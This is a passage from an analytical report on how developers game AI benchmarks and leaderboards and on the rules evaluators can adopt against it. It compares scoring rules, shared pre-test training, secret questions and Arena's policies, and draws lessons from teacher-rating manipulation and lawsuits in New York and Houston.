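These results can be hard to turn into a ranking because majorities can form a cycle, as in the earlier five-task example. Gordienko and colleagues found that one model on each benchmark beat every other head to head, which settles first place but doesn't rule out cycles among the lower ranks.

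Any method of resolving a cycle can let a third model affect how two others rank against each other. In the five-task example, A beat G, G beat B and B beat A, and an evaluator might reasonably have listed all three as tied. After G trained on two tasks, it beat both rivals, and the order became G, B, A. B now ranked above A instead of tying with it, although B beat A by three tasks to two both before and after G's training. Ranking models by the number of rivals they beat has the same problem, because A would lose its win over G.

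The safest option is to publish the head-to-head results themselves. A buyer choosing between two models can look up their result, which no third developer can alter. But a grid for 22 models has 231 results, and few people would read it when another site offers a single list.

Passing one particular rival can also take little effort under pairwise majority. If that rival does better in 35 of MMLU's 57 subjects, a developer has to reverse the result in only seven of them. The study's figures for this rule are high because the developer must also beat every other model.

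### A frozen reference panel

To keep the advantages of win rates while protecting models from the effects of others' gaming, an evaluator can compare every entrant with a reference panel, a fixed set of vetted models. An entrant's score is the share of the panel it beats on each task, averaged over tasks. If a developer games the test with a model outside the panel, that model's score rises but the other entrants' scores stay the same.

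The same idea works with votes. The evaluator fixes the strengths of the panel models and pairs each new entrant only with them. The entrant's score then depends on its own contests and on the panel, but not on other newcomers.

The closest school example in Barlevy and Neal's survey of pay schemes is POINT, an experiment in Tennessee. It based teachers' targets on results from earlier years, so teachers competed with their peers' past performance rather than with each other. Barlevy and Neal thought such demanding targets might not survive in a permanent programme, because teachers would have reason to push for easier ones. Similarly, developers might push an evaluator for a weaker panel, although that would help their rivals too.

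The choice of panel members can greatly affect a single model's result. *The One-Word Census* (2026) scored 105 language models by how unusual their short answers were compared with those of a pooled panel of the other models. Removing each model's relatives from its panel hardly changed the overall ranking (rank correlation 0.993), but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the largest family in the panel, moved from 25th place to 17th. An evaluator could avoid most of this effect by including only one or two models from each developer.

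Vetting matters even more with a frozen panel, because any errors in its scores remain. If a panel member had trained on a task, every later entrant scoring between that member's inflated score and the score it would have earned without that training would lose a win it should have had. Entrants outside that range would be unaffected, so the error could also put models that hadn't gamed the benchmark in the wrong order.

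A panel also becomes less useful as models improve. Once the leading models beat every member on every task, they all score 100% and the evaluator can't tell them apart. Scores based on votes lose precision more gradually. An entrant 400 Elo points stronger than its opponents wins about 91% of its contests, and the evaluator needs about three times as many votes to measure its strength as precisely as it could against equal opponents. At 800 points, the evaluator needs about 25 times as many.

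Replacing the panel brings back part of the original problem. To keep old and new scores comparable, the evaluator has to run some of the same models against both panels, and gaming by any of those models could distort the comparison. It may be safer to start a new table with each panel and not compare scores across tables.

Freezing the panel's *results* also removes the protection against shocks that affect every model. If the test software slows down after the panel has run, only the new entrants' scores are affected. The evaluator should therefore keep the same panel models but rerun them with each new group of entrants. This works only if the models remain available. By the time of *The One-Word Census*, three of the 44 models in its previous edition were no longer being served. Models with downloadable weights are a better choice because the evaluator can keep a copy.

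Such a panel would work particularly well with new questions. Its members can't have trained on questions written after their release, so the evaluator could change the test every time, as Barlevy and Neal recommend, without trusting the current entrants. Developers could still target the panel, for example by tuning a model to win votes against its members by exploiting their known habits. Keeping the membership secret would make that harder, but outsiders would then have to trust the vetting.

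No study seems to have measured how many tasks a developer would have to game to win against a frozen panel. While the panel resembles the current field, the number should be about the same as under mean win rate, because in both cases a perfect score on a task earns no more than first place. As the panel falls behind, strong models will have nearly equal scores, and a few gamed tasks could decide their order.

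### Giving copies less weight

Most proposed changes to the formula for vote leaderboards deal with copies. Fleisig and colleagues borrowed their proposal from elections in the Pacific. Kiribati has used the Borda count for some elections, and political scientists have documented parties there winning by nominating extra candidates. Nauru uses a variant in which a voter's first choice gets one point, the second gets half a point, and the third gets a third of a point. Nominating extra candidates seems to work much less well there.

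The version for leaderboards, *harmonic weighting*, first ranks the models by their head-to-head results. It then gives wins by the model in place *r* the weight

(1 − β) + β/*r*

and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the weighted wins. If β is 0, every win counts equally. If β is 0.75, wins by the first-placed model count fully, wins by the tenth count for about a third, and wins by the last of 55 models count for about a quarter. Copies often help a model by beating its rivals, and a low-ranked copy's wins now do less damage.

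The researchers tried five values of β on the Arena data, each time adding up to ten copies of whichever model helped most. The last column of this table converts the rank correlation they report into the number of pairs, out of 1,485, that the weighting alone reorders.

| β | Largest boost from copies (places) | Average boost (places) | Pairs reordered without any copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 0 |
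| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | about 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which cut the largest boost from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average boost. An evaluator might do better with 0.5, which lowers both figures and reorders about half as many pairs when nobody is cheating. But the differences in the average are small and all come from a single set of votes, so the best value could be different with other votes.

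The weights depend on the ranking, so if a model raises its rank by gaming, its wins will count for more, which could increase its effect on other models. Fleisig and colleagues leave the rule's effect on other kinds of manipulation to future work.

Another approach is to give less weight to models that resemble each other. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) developed it in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* for reward models, which are trained on people's choices between answers and then used to train chatbots. Their method gives an answer less weight in the Bradley-Terry fit if the data contain similar answers. They prove that adding a near-duplicate then hardly changes the result. In an experiment with AI judges and answers to a single prompt, duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than theirs.

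On a leaderboard, the method would treat eleven identical copies of a model roughly as one. In the earlier example with 100 votes per pair, A led B by six wins because A did better against G, and each extra copy of G would have added ten wins to that lead. If each of the eleven copies counted for one eleventh, A's lead would stay at six.

But the evaluator would need a reliable measure of how similar two models are. Hays and colleagues doubt that leaderboard operators can get one, because the operators may not have access to the inner workings of private models and a developer can change a copy slightly to avoid detection. An honest developer whose model happens to resemble a popular one could also lose influence over the table.

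Fleisig and colleagues also outline a formula that gives less and less weight to repeated contests with similar questions and answers. It might limit attempts to flood a leaderboard with questions in the language a model handles best, but they have worked it out only in theory.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues' method, You-Rank-We-Rank, does not require identifying copies. Each developer ranks its own models in advance. The leaderboard then calculates the usual scores and lowers any model that scored above one its developer had ranked higher, so no model finishes ahead of its developer's top choice.

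Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model and names the first as the better one. If the first scores 1510 and the second 1490, both scores stand. If the scores are reversed, the leaderboard lowers the second copy's score to 1490. Either way, the developer's best score is the first copy's, so entering the second gives no extra chance of a lucky result unless the developer knows in advance which copy will be lucky.

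In simulations based on Arena's tables, entering up to five copies of a model gave almost no advantage on average. A few models in the middle of small tables still rose by up to two places, because copies also change the mix of opponents each model faces.

The method can make the ranking more accurate as well. If developers rank their models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in the scores. In simulations with about 300 models, it still helped when developers made a moderate number of mistakes, and did harm only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models. (The machine learning conference ICML has tried a related idea, in which authors rank their own papers to help correct the reviewers' scores.)

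However, developers may have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company has a private model and a slightly weaker one with downloadable weights, and cares mainly about ranking first among downloadable models. If it truthfully lists the private model first, an unlucky score for that model will lower the other's score too. It can avoid this by listing the weaker model first.

Hays and colleagues offer two remedies. The leaderboard can apply the correction separately within each table. A developer that enters each model once then has no reason to lie, but two models may appear in opposite orders in different tables. Alternatively, the leaderboard can apply the correction only where the models' confidence intervals overlap, so a developer's ranking stops mattering once there are enough votes to settle the order.

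A developer could still get around the method by entering copies of a model one at a time. It would wait for each copy's score, then enter another and rank it above all the earlier ones, until one scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues assume in their analysis that all models enter together, and they leave this problem open.

You-Rank-We-Rank also doesn't stop a developer from tuning a single model to please voters. The scores still come from the Bradley-Terry model, so the tuned model can still distort other models' scores. But the method requires very little of honest developers, and it seems to be the best available defense against copies on a leaderboard whose operator can't inspect the entrants.

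### Comparing the rules

The mean is probably the best choice for a benchmark meant for comparing many models, not just finding the winner, if the tasks have comparable scales and every model can attempt all of them. If the metrics aren't comparable, a rerun panel preserves most of the benefits of win rates with less risk that gaming by some models will distort the scores of others. Mean win rate is easier to justify for a contest that rewards only first place.

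The percentages in the table are the typical share of tasks a developer must train on to come first. The first figure is for MMLU and the second is for BIG-Bench Hard.

| Rule | Can a third entrant change my score? | Can it reverse two honest models? | How hard is first place to game? | What data does the rule need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | No | No | 28%, 54% | Scores on the same tasks, on comparable scales |
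| Median | No | No | 40%, 50% | Scores on the same tasks, on comparable scales |
| Mean win rate | Yes | Yes | 78%, 92% | Every model's order on the same tasks, with any metrics |
| Pairwise majority | Not in head-to-head results | Not head to head, but possibly in a full ranking | 51%, 50% | Each pair's order on tasks that both took |
| Win rate against a frozen panel | Only if it is in the panel | Only if it is in the panel | Not measured; probably similar to mean win rate while the panel is current | Results for vetted panel models, ideally rerun with each new group |
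| Standard Bradley-Terry | Yes | Yes | Not measured in tasks; extra copies can help a lot | Votes linking all the models |
| Harmonic weighting | Yes | Yes | Not measured in tasks; copies give smaller extreme boosts | Votes linking all the models |
| You-Rank-We-Rank | Yes | Yes | Copies entered together barely help; other gaming works as before | Votes, plus each developer's ranking of its own models |

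## Setting rules for entry and testing

A scoring rule limits how much one developer's gaming affects other entrants' relative scores, but rules on entry and testing can reduce the gaming itself. An evaluator can restrict how many models a developer enters, prepare every model in the same way, keep the questions secret or run the tests itself. These rules have to overcome a strong incentive to game the test, because a developer that stays honest loses places to rivals that don't.

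### What an honest developer loses

Suppose developer A's model would score 70 without gaming the test and developer B's would score 68. Either developer can add 5 points by training on questions in the test's style, which costs $1 million. First place is worth $10 million and second place $4 million. The table shows what each developer has left after costs, in millions of dollars.

| | B stays honest | B games |
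|---|---|---|
| A stays honest | A 10, B 4 | A 4, B 9 |
| A games | A 9, B 4 | A 9, B 3 |

If A and B are both honest, B can gain 5 by gaming. A then drops from 10 to 4 despite having the better model, but can get back to 9 by gaming too. B's gaming no longer helps it, so B stops. A can then save effort by stopping as well, which makes both honest again, and the cycle can repeat.

The earlier finding that current benchmarks generally have no stable outcome comes from a game of this kind. Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible stable outcome is that nobody games the benchmark. This outcome exists only if, for every model, the effort of passing the model just above is at least as great as the value of the higher place. The example fails this condition because the effort is 1 and the value is 6. The condition is most likely to fail when models have similar scores, as they do on a test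 that is too easy or too hard for all of them.

The proof covers only outcomes in which each developer settles on one choice. If developers can choose at random, the example does have a stable pattern, in which A games five times in six and B once in six. B comes first only when it games and A doesn't, which happens one time in 36. The ranking is usually right, but only because A, the developer of the better model, usually spends resources on gaming to stay first. If A refused on principle to game, B would game every time and always come first.

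### Rewards that rise in small steps

The incentive depends on the difference in reward between neighbouring places. Suppose four developers compete for a total reward of 10, and passing the next model costs 2. If the winner takes everything, the second-placed developer can gain 10 by passing the first. If the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, moving up a place gains only 1 and isn't worth the cost. When the top few places share the reward equally, the incentive is concentrated at the cutoff. (Two sentences in the paper by Chen and colleagues blame small gaps in reward, but their theorem shows that large ones cause the problem.)

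Evaluators seldom control these rewards, which come mostly from customers, investors and the press, but they do control how they present results. "Top ten" badges and tiers create cutoffs. Publishing scores with margins of error and no rank numbers would probably make the rewards rise more smoothly with score, although journalists could still work out the ranks.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies a game in which a small improvement earns a small reward. Each developer divides its investment among abilities such as mathematics and coding, and its payoff is its average win rate minus its costs. The game has a stable outcome if the returns on investment diminish fast enough. Investment in this game produces real ability, so the result doesn't cover gaming directly, but it suggests that smoother rewards make competition more stable.

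The study also used data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged behind competitors, and the top of the table became more crowded, although developers kept their particular strengths. Crowding makes it easier to pass the next model, so the temptation to game may grow even if nobody becomes less honest. Gaming could also have caused some of the crowding, since the study relies partly on Arena's scores.

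*Performance Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar problem in machine learning competitions, where contestants submit many versions and tune their settings until one scores well on a fixed set of data. The host usually wants a method that also works on future problems, but checking thousands of entries by hand is expensive, so this "benchmark hacking" continues. A host could instead judge entries on data collected after the contest closes. Contestants would then gain little from tuning to the old data, but the host would have to wait for the results and pay for a second data set.

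### Giving every model the same preparation

With *tune-before-test*, the evaluator gives every model the same training for the task before scoring it. In the example with A and B, this training would add the 5 points to both models, for scores of 75 and 73. If more training could add only 1 further point, B couldn't catch A, so B's developer would have no reason to try it and A's developer would have no need to defend A's place.

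Chen and colleagues prove that enough shared training leads to an outcome in which nobody games and the models rank by underlying quality. The proof needs these conditions:

- With equal preparation, a better model scores higher.
- Each extra unit of preparation improves the score by no more than the last one did, and the score approaches a ceiling.
- The higher the target score, the more extra preparation a weaker model needs to match a stronger one, or at least no less.
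- Each extra unit of preparation costs the developer at least as much as the last.

The model also leaves out random error in the scores and assumes that developers know the quality of each other's models, which is unrealistic for unreleased ones.

To check the conditions on test scores, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on nine benchmarks, using size as a stand-in for quality. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, one model would have needed 18 extra training steps to pass the next. After 3,000 steps of shared training, it would have needed 384,668. Each step uses eight practice questions, so a developer would need about 3 million questions to pass the next model after a shared course of 24,000. These figures come from curves fitted to the training results, and the larger one is a rough estimate.

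The amount of shared training needed depends on how much a higher place is worth. Under their formula, it grows roughly as

(value of the higher place / effort needed to catch up without shared training)^γ

where both quantities are in training steps and γ is the weaker model's learning rate divided by the stronger model's. In their example, catching up takes 13.7 steps, the higher place is worth 1,000 steps and γ is 0.33, so about 4 shared steps are enough. If both models learned equally fast, γ would be 1 and the answer would be about 73.

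The difference matters more when the stakes are higher. If the place is worth 10 million steps, the formula gives about 86 shared steps with γ at 0.33 and about 730,000 with γ at 1. These are only orders of magnitude because the formula omits a constant factor. The method therefore needs few shared steps if better models learn much faster from practice. The experiment supports this for models of different sizes from one developer, but it doesn't show that it holds for competing models from different companies.

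The choice of practice material can also change the results. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source. An evaluator could therefore favour some entrants by accident, and developers would have a reason to lobby for material that suits their models.

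Their alternative needs almost no practice material. The evaluator first trains the model on one question with a known answer, so that it learns the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and the training rewards answers that match its most common one. This second stage doesn't use the correct answers. Changing the starting question altered accuracy on MATH-500 by less than one point.

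Wang and Heckel used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further. In the published scores, those versions averaged 27 points more than the base model, but the gap almost disappeared after the shared preparation. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains came from familiarity with the task. On MATH-500, some of the base model's improvement could instead come from recall, since there is good evidence that it had memorised part of that test. But the gap also shrank on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, so memorised answers can't fully explain the result.

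Tune-before-test gives every model the same practice questions before the test, which reduces the advantage of having already practised in the test's style. It probably does much less against leaked answers, because a model that has memorised them keeps that advantage after the shared practice. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not separate what a model can do from how well it adapts. A buyer who will use the model as sold may care more about its score without the extra training.

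The evaluator has to pay for a training run for each entrant on each benchmark. With open-weight models, it needs only computing power. With a closed model, it needs the developer to provide a training service, run the training itself or hand the weights to someone both sides trust. If the developer runs the training, the evaluator has to trust the company whose behaviour the rule is meant to control. Both sets of experiments used open-weight models, so the method is much closer to practical for those than for the closed models that lead most leaderboards.

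### How New York stopped teachers inflating exam scores

New York's high schools provide unusually good evidence that testing rules can stop manipulation. Pupils there must pass the Regents examinations to graduate. Until 2012, teachers at each pupil's own school marked the exams. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with important pass marks at 55 and 65. Schools had to re-mark mathematics and science papers that scored from 60 to 64, using different teachers for the open questions. This was meant to improve accuracy, but it also gave teachers a chance to add the points needed to reach 65.

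Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied about 1.6 million of these exams taken in New York City from 2004 to 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of papers at each score, leaving out the scores around the pass marks, and used it to estimate how many papers should have had those scores. Suppose the curve predicts 500 papers from 60 to 64 and 100 at 65, but the real numbers are 280 and 320. That is 220 too few below the pass mark and 220 too many at it, so teachers probably raised about 220 scores.

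By this method, teachers had inflated the scores on about 6% of all exams and on more than 40% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short of a pass mark. The practice was widespread, but its extent varied by school. Teachers inflated 24% of the scores close to a pass mark at a school near the bottom of the range, and 56% at a school near the top. A strict school would therefore have reported a lower pass rate than an equally good but lenient one.

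In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking papers just below the pass marks, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the papers at a few central sites, and the remaining manipulation disappeared.

Correcting marking errors can't easily explain the original pattern, because it would have moved some scores down as well as up. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important cutoffs, but the state marked those centrally, and their scores showed no similar jump. The method can detect only manipulation that clusters at a pass mark. It would miss teachers being slightly generous to everyone, because the curve would stay smooth.

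The reforms worked without lowering the stakes. Manipulation had been at least as common before the city and federal governments began to hold schools accountable for their results, and it was no more common in schools where staff could earn a bonus for good results. Dee and colleagues think many teachers simply wanted to save pupils from failing. AI developers have stronger financial motives and more ways around a rule, so a similar reform might not work as completely for benchmarks.

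### Running the tests centrally

A developer that reports its own model's score on a benchmark it ran itself is much like a school marking its own pupils. OpenBlock could alter the time limits on Terminal-Bench only because it ran its own agent. An evaluator that runs every entrant itself can hold the time limit, number of attempts and tools constant.

A benchmark also needs a rule on reruns. If developers can ask for another run after a disappointing score and keep the better result, scores will rise as they did when New York's teachers re-marked only narrow failures. Keeping the higher score from two equally reliable runs adds a little over half a standard error on average. Rerunning every entrant and averaging the results would avoid this bias, as would allowing reruns only for documented technical faults.

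Running every model centrally is expensive, and a single setup can suit some models better than others. It is also less secure for closed models, because the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's servers. The developer could save the questions, or recognise the evaluator's account and supply a stronger version of the model. The evaluator can make itself harder to recognise by buying access through an ordinary customer account.

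### Secret and changing questions

Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them in advance. It can also encourage developers to improve a wider range of abilities. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that may know of important tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The developer has no reason to work on those tasks if the evaluator publishes a fixed list. If the tasks are instead drawn at random from a secret list, the developer prepares for everything it thinks might be on the list, possibly including tasks that aren't.

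The advantage fades as developers learn from each round what kinds of tasks the evaluator tends to use. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks, and a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the evaluator uses and reveals 10 tasks a month, the model's monthly score has a standard error of about 6 points. With 50 tasks a month, the standard error falls to less than 3 points, but developers see 600 tasks in a year instead of 120.

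Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much society can lose when developers specialise in the tasks they expect. After a year at 10 tasks a month, the limit is 43% of the largest possible difference between two models on a task. At 50 a month, it is 150%, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 100%. The limit reaches 100% once the number of tasks developers have seen is a third of the number that exist. The actual loss could be much smaller than the limit. Testing every entrant on the same draw of tasks would also remove some of the noise from comparisons.

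The evaluator has to add new kinds of task as well as new questions of the existing kinds, because developers are learning which kinds to expect. Choosing these tasks requires information about what people use models for, and adding them makes scores from different years harder to compare.

Secret tests are already common. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, bases 60% of version 5 of its index on tests that are either entirely private or have private answers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026). Withholding only the answers is weaker protection, since a developer can work many of them out and train on them.

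The main drawback of keeping questions private is that outsiders can't find faulty questions or cheating agents the way they did on Terminal-Bench. An evaluator can let outsiders do some of this checking later by publishing each set of questions, with every model's answers, after replacing it.

An evaluator can use a second, unpublicised test to check for gaming, because a model that does unusually badly on it may have gamed the main test. The evaluator shouldn't publish a ranking based on the second test or penalise a model solely for a low score on it, since either would give developers a reason to target it.

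### Limits on variants and withdrawn results

Limiting the number of variants a developer can test reduces how much it can gain from luck. Among 27 equally good variants, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high, compared with about 0.85 among three.

Singh and colleagues suggest limiting how many variants a developer can test at the same time, for example to three. A developer could still test nine batches of three, one after another, and choose from 27 results. A limit on the total number of variants tested for each public release would be stricter, although a developer might then split one release into several or enter models through a partner.

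They also want the leaderboard to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants. Readers could then see whether a high score was typical or the best of many. But if the leaderboard added all 27 variants to the main table, they would act as clones and could change other models' scores. It would be better to publish the results on a separate page and leave the variants' votes out of the main calculation. Some developers might stop testing early versions on the site if every failure became public, which would make the site less appealing to visitors who want to try those versions.

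A milder rule would require the leaderboard to disclose only how many variants each developer tested. If the standard error is 6 points and a developer tested 27 variants, a reader would know that about 12 points of its score could be luck. That is an upper estimate, because some variants really are better than others. The reader can't tell how much better without the individual scores.

On a vote leaderboard, the evaluator can remove this kind of luck by ignoring all votes from before the final version was chosen. Suppose the chosen variant gained 11 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes, in line with LMArena's estimate. If those votes still count, about 5.5 points remain after another 3,000 votes and about 1 point after another 27,000. Ignoring them removes the whole advantage at once. The developer still keeps whatever it gained by tuning the model to please voters, so the evaluator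 also needs to limit the number of variants.

### What Arena has adopted

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations to Arena in 2025. The table compares them with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current policy | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every result permanently, including private variants | Arena always publishes the result once it starts testing a public model. Developers get results for unreleased models privately and can withdraw those models. | Only for public models |
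| Set a public limit on private variants | Developers can test several variants, subject to Arena's capacity. | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena can retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or worse and more expensive than others. It sets no shares. | No |
| Choose the pairs that most reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with exceptions for leaderboard integrity and user experience. | Partly |
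| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from its contests. | Yes |

Arena hasn't accepted that multiple entries are unfair. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked while there was capacity. Small companies benefit less from this than large ones, though, because training dozens of variants is expensive. The entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) from late April to 26 October 2026 include no limit on variants.

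The rules for models tested before release are stricter than the table suggests. If a developer wants a score published at launch, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. This rule addresses the Llama 4 Maverick case, after which Arena promised to update its policies, according to the statement reproduced in Willison. The rule depends on Arena noticing differences, and small ones are hard to notice.

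When a model's score is based on votes from before its release, Arena also labels the score preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. This is an improvement, but the policy doesn't specify whether the old votes then stop counting, or whether votes against unreleased models affect the scores of public ones. At least 20% of contests must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. If votes from those contests count, a developer with many private variants could be changing its rivals' scores without any of the variants appearing in the table.

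Arena's sampling rule has changed only slightly. The April 2026 policy cited more frequent appearances for new and leading models as an example of an exception. The current policy omits the example but keeps the exception for user experience, so Arena could still show those models more often. Equal sampling would stop a gamed model from gaining extra influence just by appearing more often. It would also use many votes on predictable contests, so Singh and colleagues prefer to concentrate votes on uncertain pairs.

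Arena has become more open about its calculations. In May 2026, for example, it announced that some of its newer votes favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation, and explained how it had corrected for both. Outsiders can check changes like these using the published code and the share of the votes that Arena releases. They can't check the selection of private variants in the same way because, according to Arena's *FAQ*, a codenamed model gets a public score only if its developer decides to release it and it meets Arena's requirements.

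Arena also has a financial reason to be cautious about limiting private tests. It earns its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. The developers most affected by a strict limit may be among Arena's customers, though this doesn't show that customers influence the rankings. Arena could reduce suspicion of such influence with little effort by publishing, with each new score, how many variants the developer had tested beforehand.

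## Correcting scores and letting entrants challenge them

Entry rules can't stop all gaming, so honest entrants also need a way to get a damaged score corrected. This is hard when scores depend on each other, because an entrant can't check its own score without everyone else's results. American teachers have sued over this problem, most notably in Houston.

### The secret formula in Houston

From the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a value-added system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average for their grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error. Teachers who scored below −2 went into the lowest of five groups. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated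 ineffective. It never came close to that goal, but it removed 20% to 25% of these teachers each year.

SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that no teacher could reproduce one. The teachers' expert witness was Jesse Rothstein, the economist who disputed Chetty and colleagues' estimates of bias. He had far more access to the code than a teacher could get, but couldn't reproduce the scores either.

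The district had also told teachers why it wouldn't promptly correct a score after finding a mistake. Changing one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas called this "house-of-cards fragility". If one wrong score can alter all the others, a teacher who wants to verify one score needs the data behind every score.

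Correcting one wrong score would usually change the others very little, but when the cutoffs are sharp, even a small change can move a teacher into a different group. Suppose the average covers 500 classes of equal size, and the district finds that it recorded one class's progress 10 points too high. Correcting this lowers the average by 0.02 points, so every other teacher's score rises by 0.02. A teacher with a standard error of one point then moves from −2.01 to −1.99 and leaves the lowest group. Houston compared its teachers with the whole state, so a single error would have changed most of their scores even less. The exceptions would be the scores of teachers who later taught the same pupils.

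Smith used "accurate" to mean only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data, including the right scores for the pupils used as a comparison. A score could be accurate in this sense even if the method didn't measure good teaching. A teacher with full access could have found a programming error or a misrecorded score. But repeating the calculation would not have exposed altered answers in someone else's classroom, because the same forged scores would produce the same result. To find those, the teacher would have had to search the data for signs of cheating, such as a large gain followed by a fall.

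### What the Houston court decided

The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process, and a teacher's right to a job under contract counts as property. Due process includes a fair chance to show that the decision rests on a mistake. Smith relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them tested independently. Smith agreed with the teachers that they too must be able to test the evidence against them.

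The district replied that teachers had no right to SAS's trade secrets. Smith accepted this, but concluded that the proper remedy would be to drop the policy and leave the secrets alone. The district also argued that a low score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Given the district's targets for removing teachers, Smith didn't believe any hearing officer could freely ignore the score.

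The teachers had not yet won, however. The district had asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. Smith refused this for the procedural due process claim, so that claim could go forward. He granted it on all the others, in which the teachers had argued that the ratings bore no rational relation to effective teaching, that the system was unconstitutionally vague and that it denied them equal protection. Paige and Amrein-Beardsley (2020), in *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit*, write that the court found a violation of the teachers' rights. That overstates a ruling that only let the claim proceed, though Smith's language left little doubt about which side had the better argument. (Amrein-Beardsley had given evidence for the teachers.)

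The two sides settled that October. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the union's account, the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the ban lasts as long as a teacher can't independently test or challenge the score. The district could therefore still dismiss teachers over value-added scores if teachers could check them. Because of the settlement, no trial or appeal tested Smith's reasoning.

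### Why other teachers lost

Teachers had already lost several federal cases about such ratings, but most of those cases concerned whether the ratings made sense, not whether a teacher could check them. In Florida, pupils' progress had to make up at least half of a teacher's rating, but the state's formula worked only for English and mathematics in certain grades. School districts rated other teachers by their pupils' results in those two subjects, or by the results of pupils they had never taught. In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), a federal appeals court acknowledged that this policy had led to some unfair results but upheld it. To win, the teachers had to show that no official could rationally believe the policy would help pupils, and even a poor rating method can pass that test.

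*Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, was about a similar policy. One teacher had received the top overall rating for two years. Then the school's rating fell from 5 to 1, which lowered the teacher's overall rating to 3 and ruled out tenure for the time being, although the observers' marks were still high. Nobody alleged cheating, but if a few mathematics teachers inflate their pupils' results one year, the school's measured progress can fall the next, and a school-wide score then lowers the art and music teachers' ratings too.

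Judge Aleta Trauger explained the ruling for readers who weren't lawyers. A policy can be "rational" in the constitutional sense and still be unreasonable, or even make things worse, so a court that upholds a policy isn't endorsing it.

The case closest to Houston is *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education*, which Judge Mattice decided in 2016. According to the complaint, Lisa Trout learned that her rating had earned her a $1,500 bonus, but the money never came. Months later she found out that a school counsellor had entered her algebra pupils' scores without telling her, and that the district had used them to give her the lowest value-added rating. By then the deadline for a grievance had passed. Mark Taylor, the other plaintiff, was rated on only 22 of his 142 pupils. The district told him that this didn't count as a grievance, because Tennessee's procedure covered only whether the data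 linked to a teacher were correct.

Trout and Taylor also argued that they couldn't see the test data behind their scores. Mattice dismissed this claim without deciding whether they should have had access to the data. A rating by itself isn't property under the Constitution, and a dispute over a bonus belongs in a state contract case. Mattice still wrote twice that the criticisms of the statistics were "not unfounded".

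These rulings conflict with the Houston decision less than it may seem. Smith also rejected the argument that the ratings were irrational. Houston's teachers got further because they risked losing their jobs and asked for the means to check their scores. Courts routinely handle claims that a number may be wrong, but rejecting the formula would require a judge to overrule elected officials on education policy.

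### Fixed quotas in New York

Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher in Great Neck, New York, won in state court under a different legal test. Her growth score, which compared her pupils' progress with that of similar pupils, fell from 14 out of 20 in 2012–13 to 1 out of 20 the next year. In both years, about two-thirds of her pupils met the state's standards, roughly twice the state average. The state had no procedure for appealing a score, so she sued.

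The state answered that it was measuring progress, not attainment, and that 26 of her 32 pupils had done worse than similar pupils elsewhere. The distinction is reasonable but works badly for pupils already near the top. One of her pupils got 64 questions right and two wrong, but the formula had predicted an even better result, so this pupil counted as 27 out of 100 towards her score.

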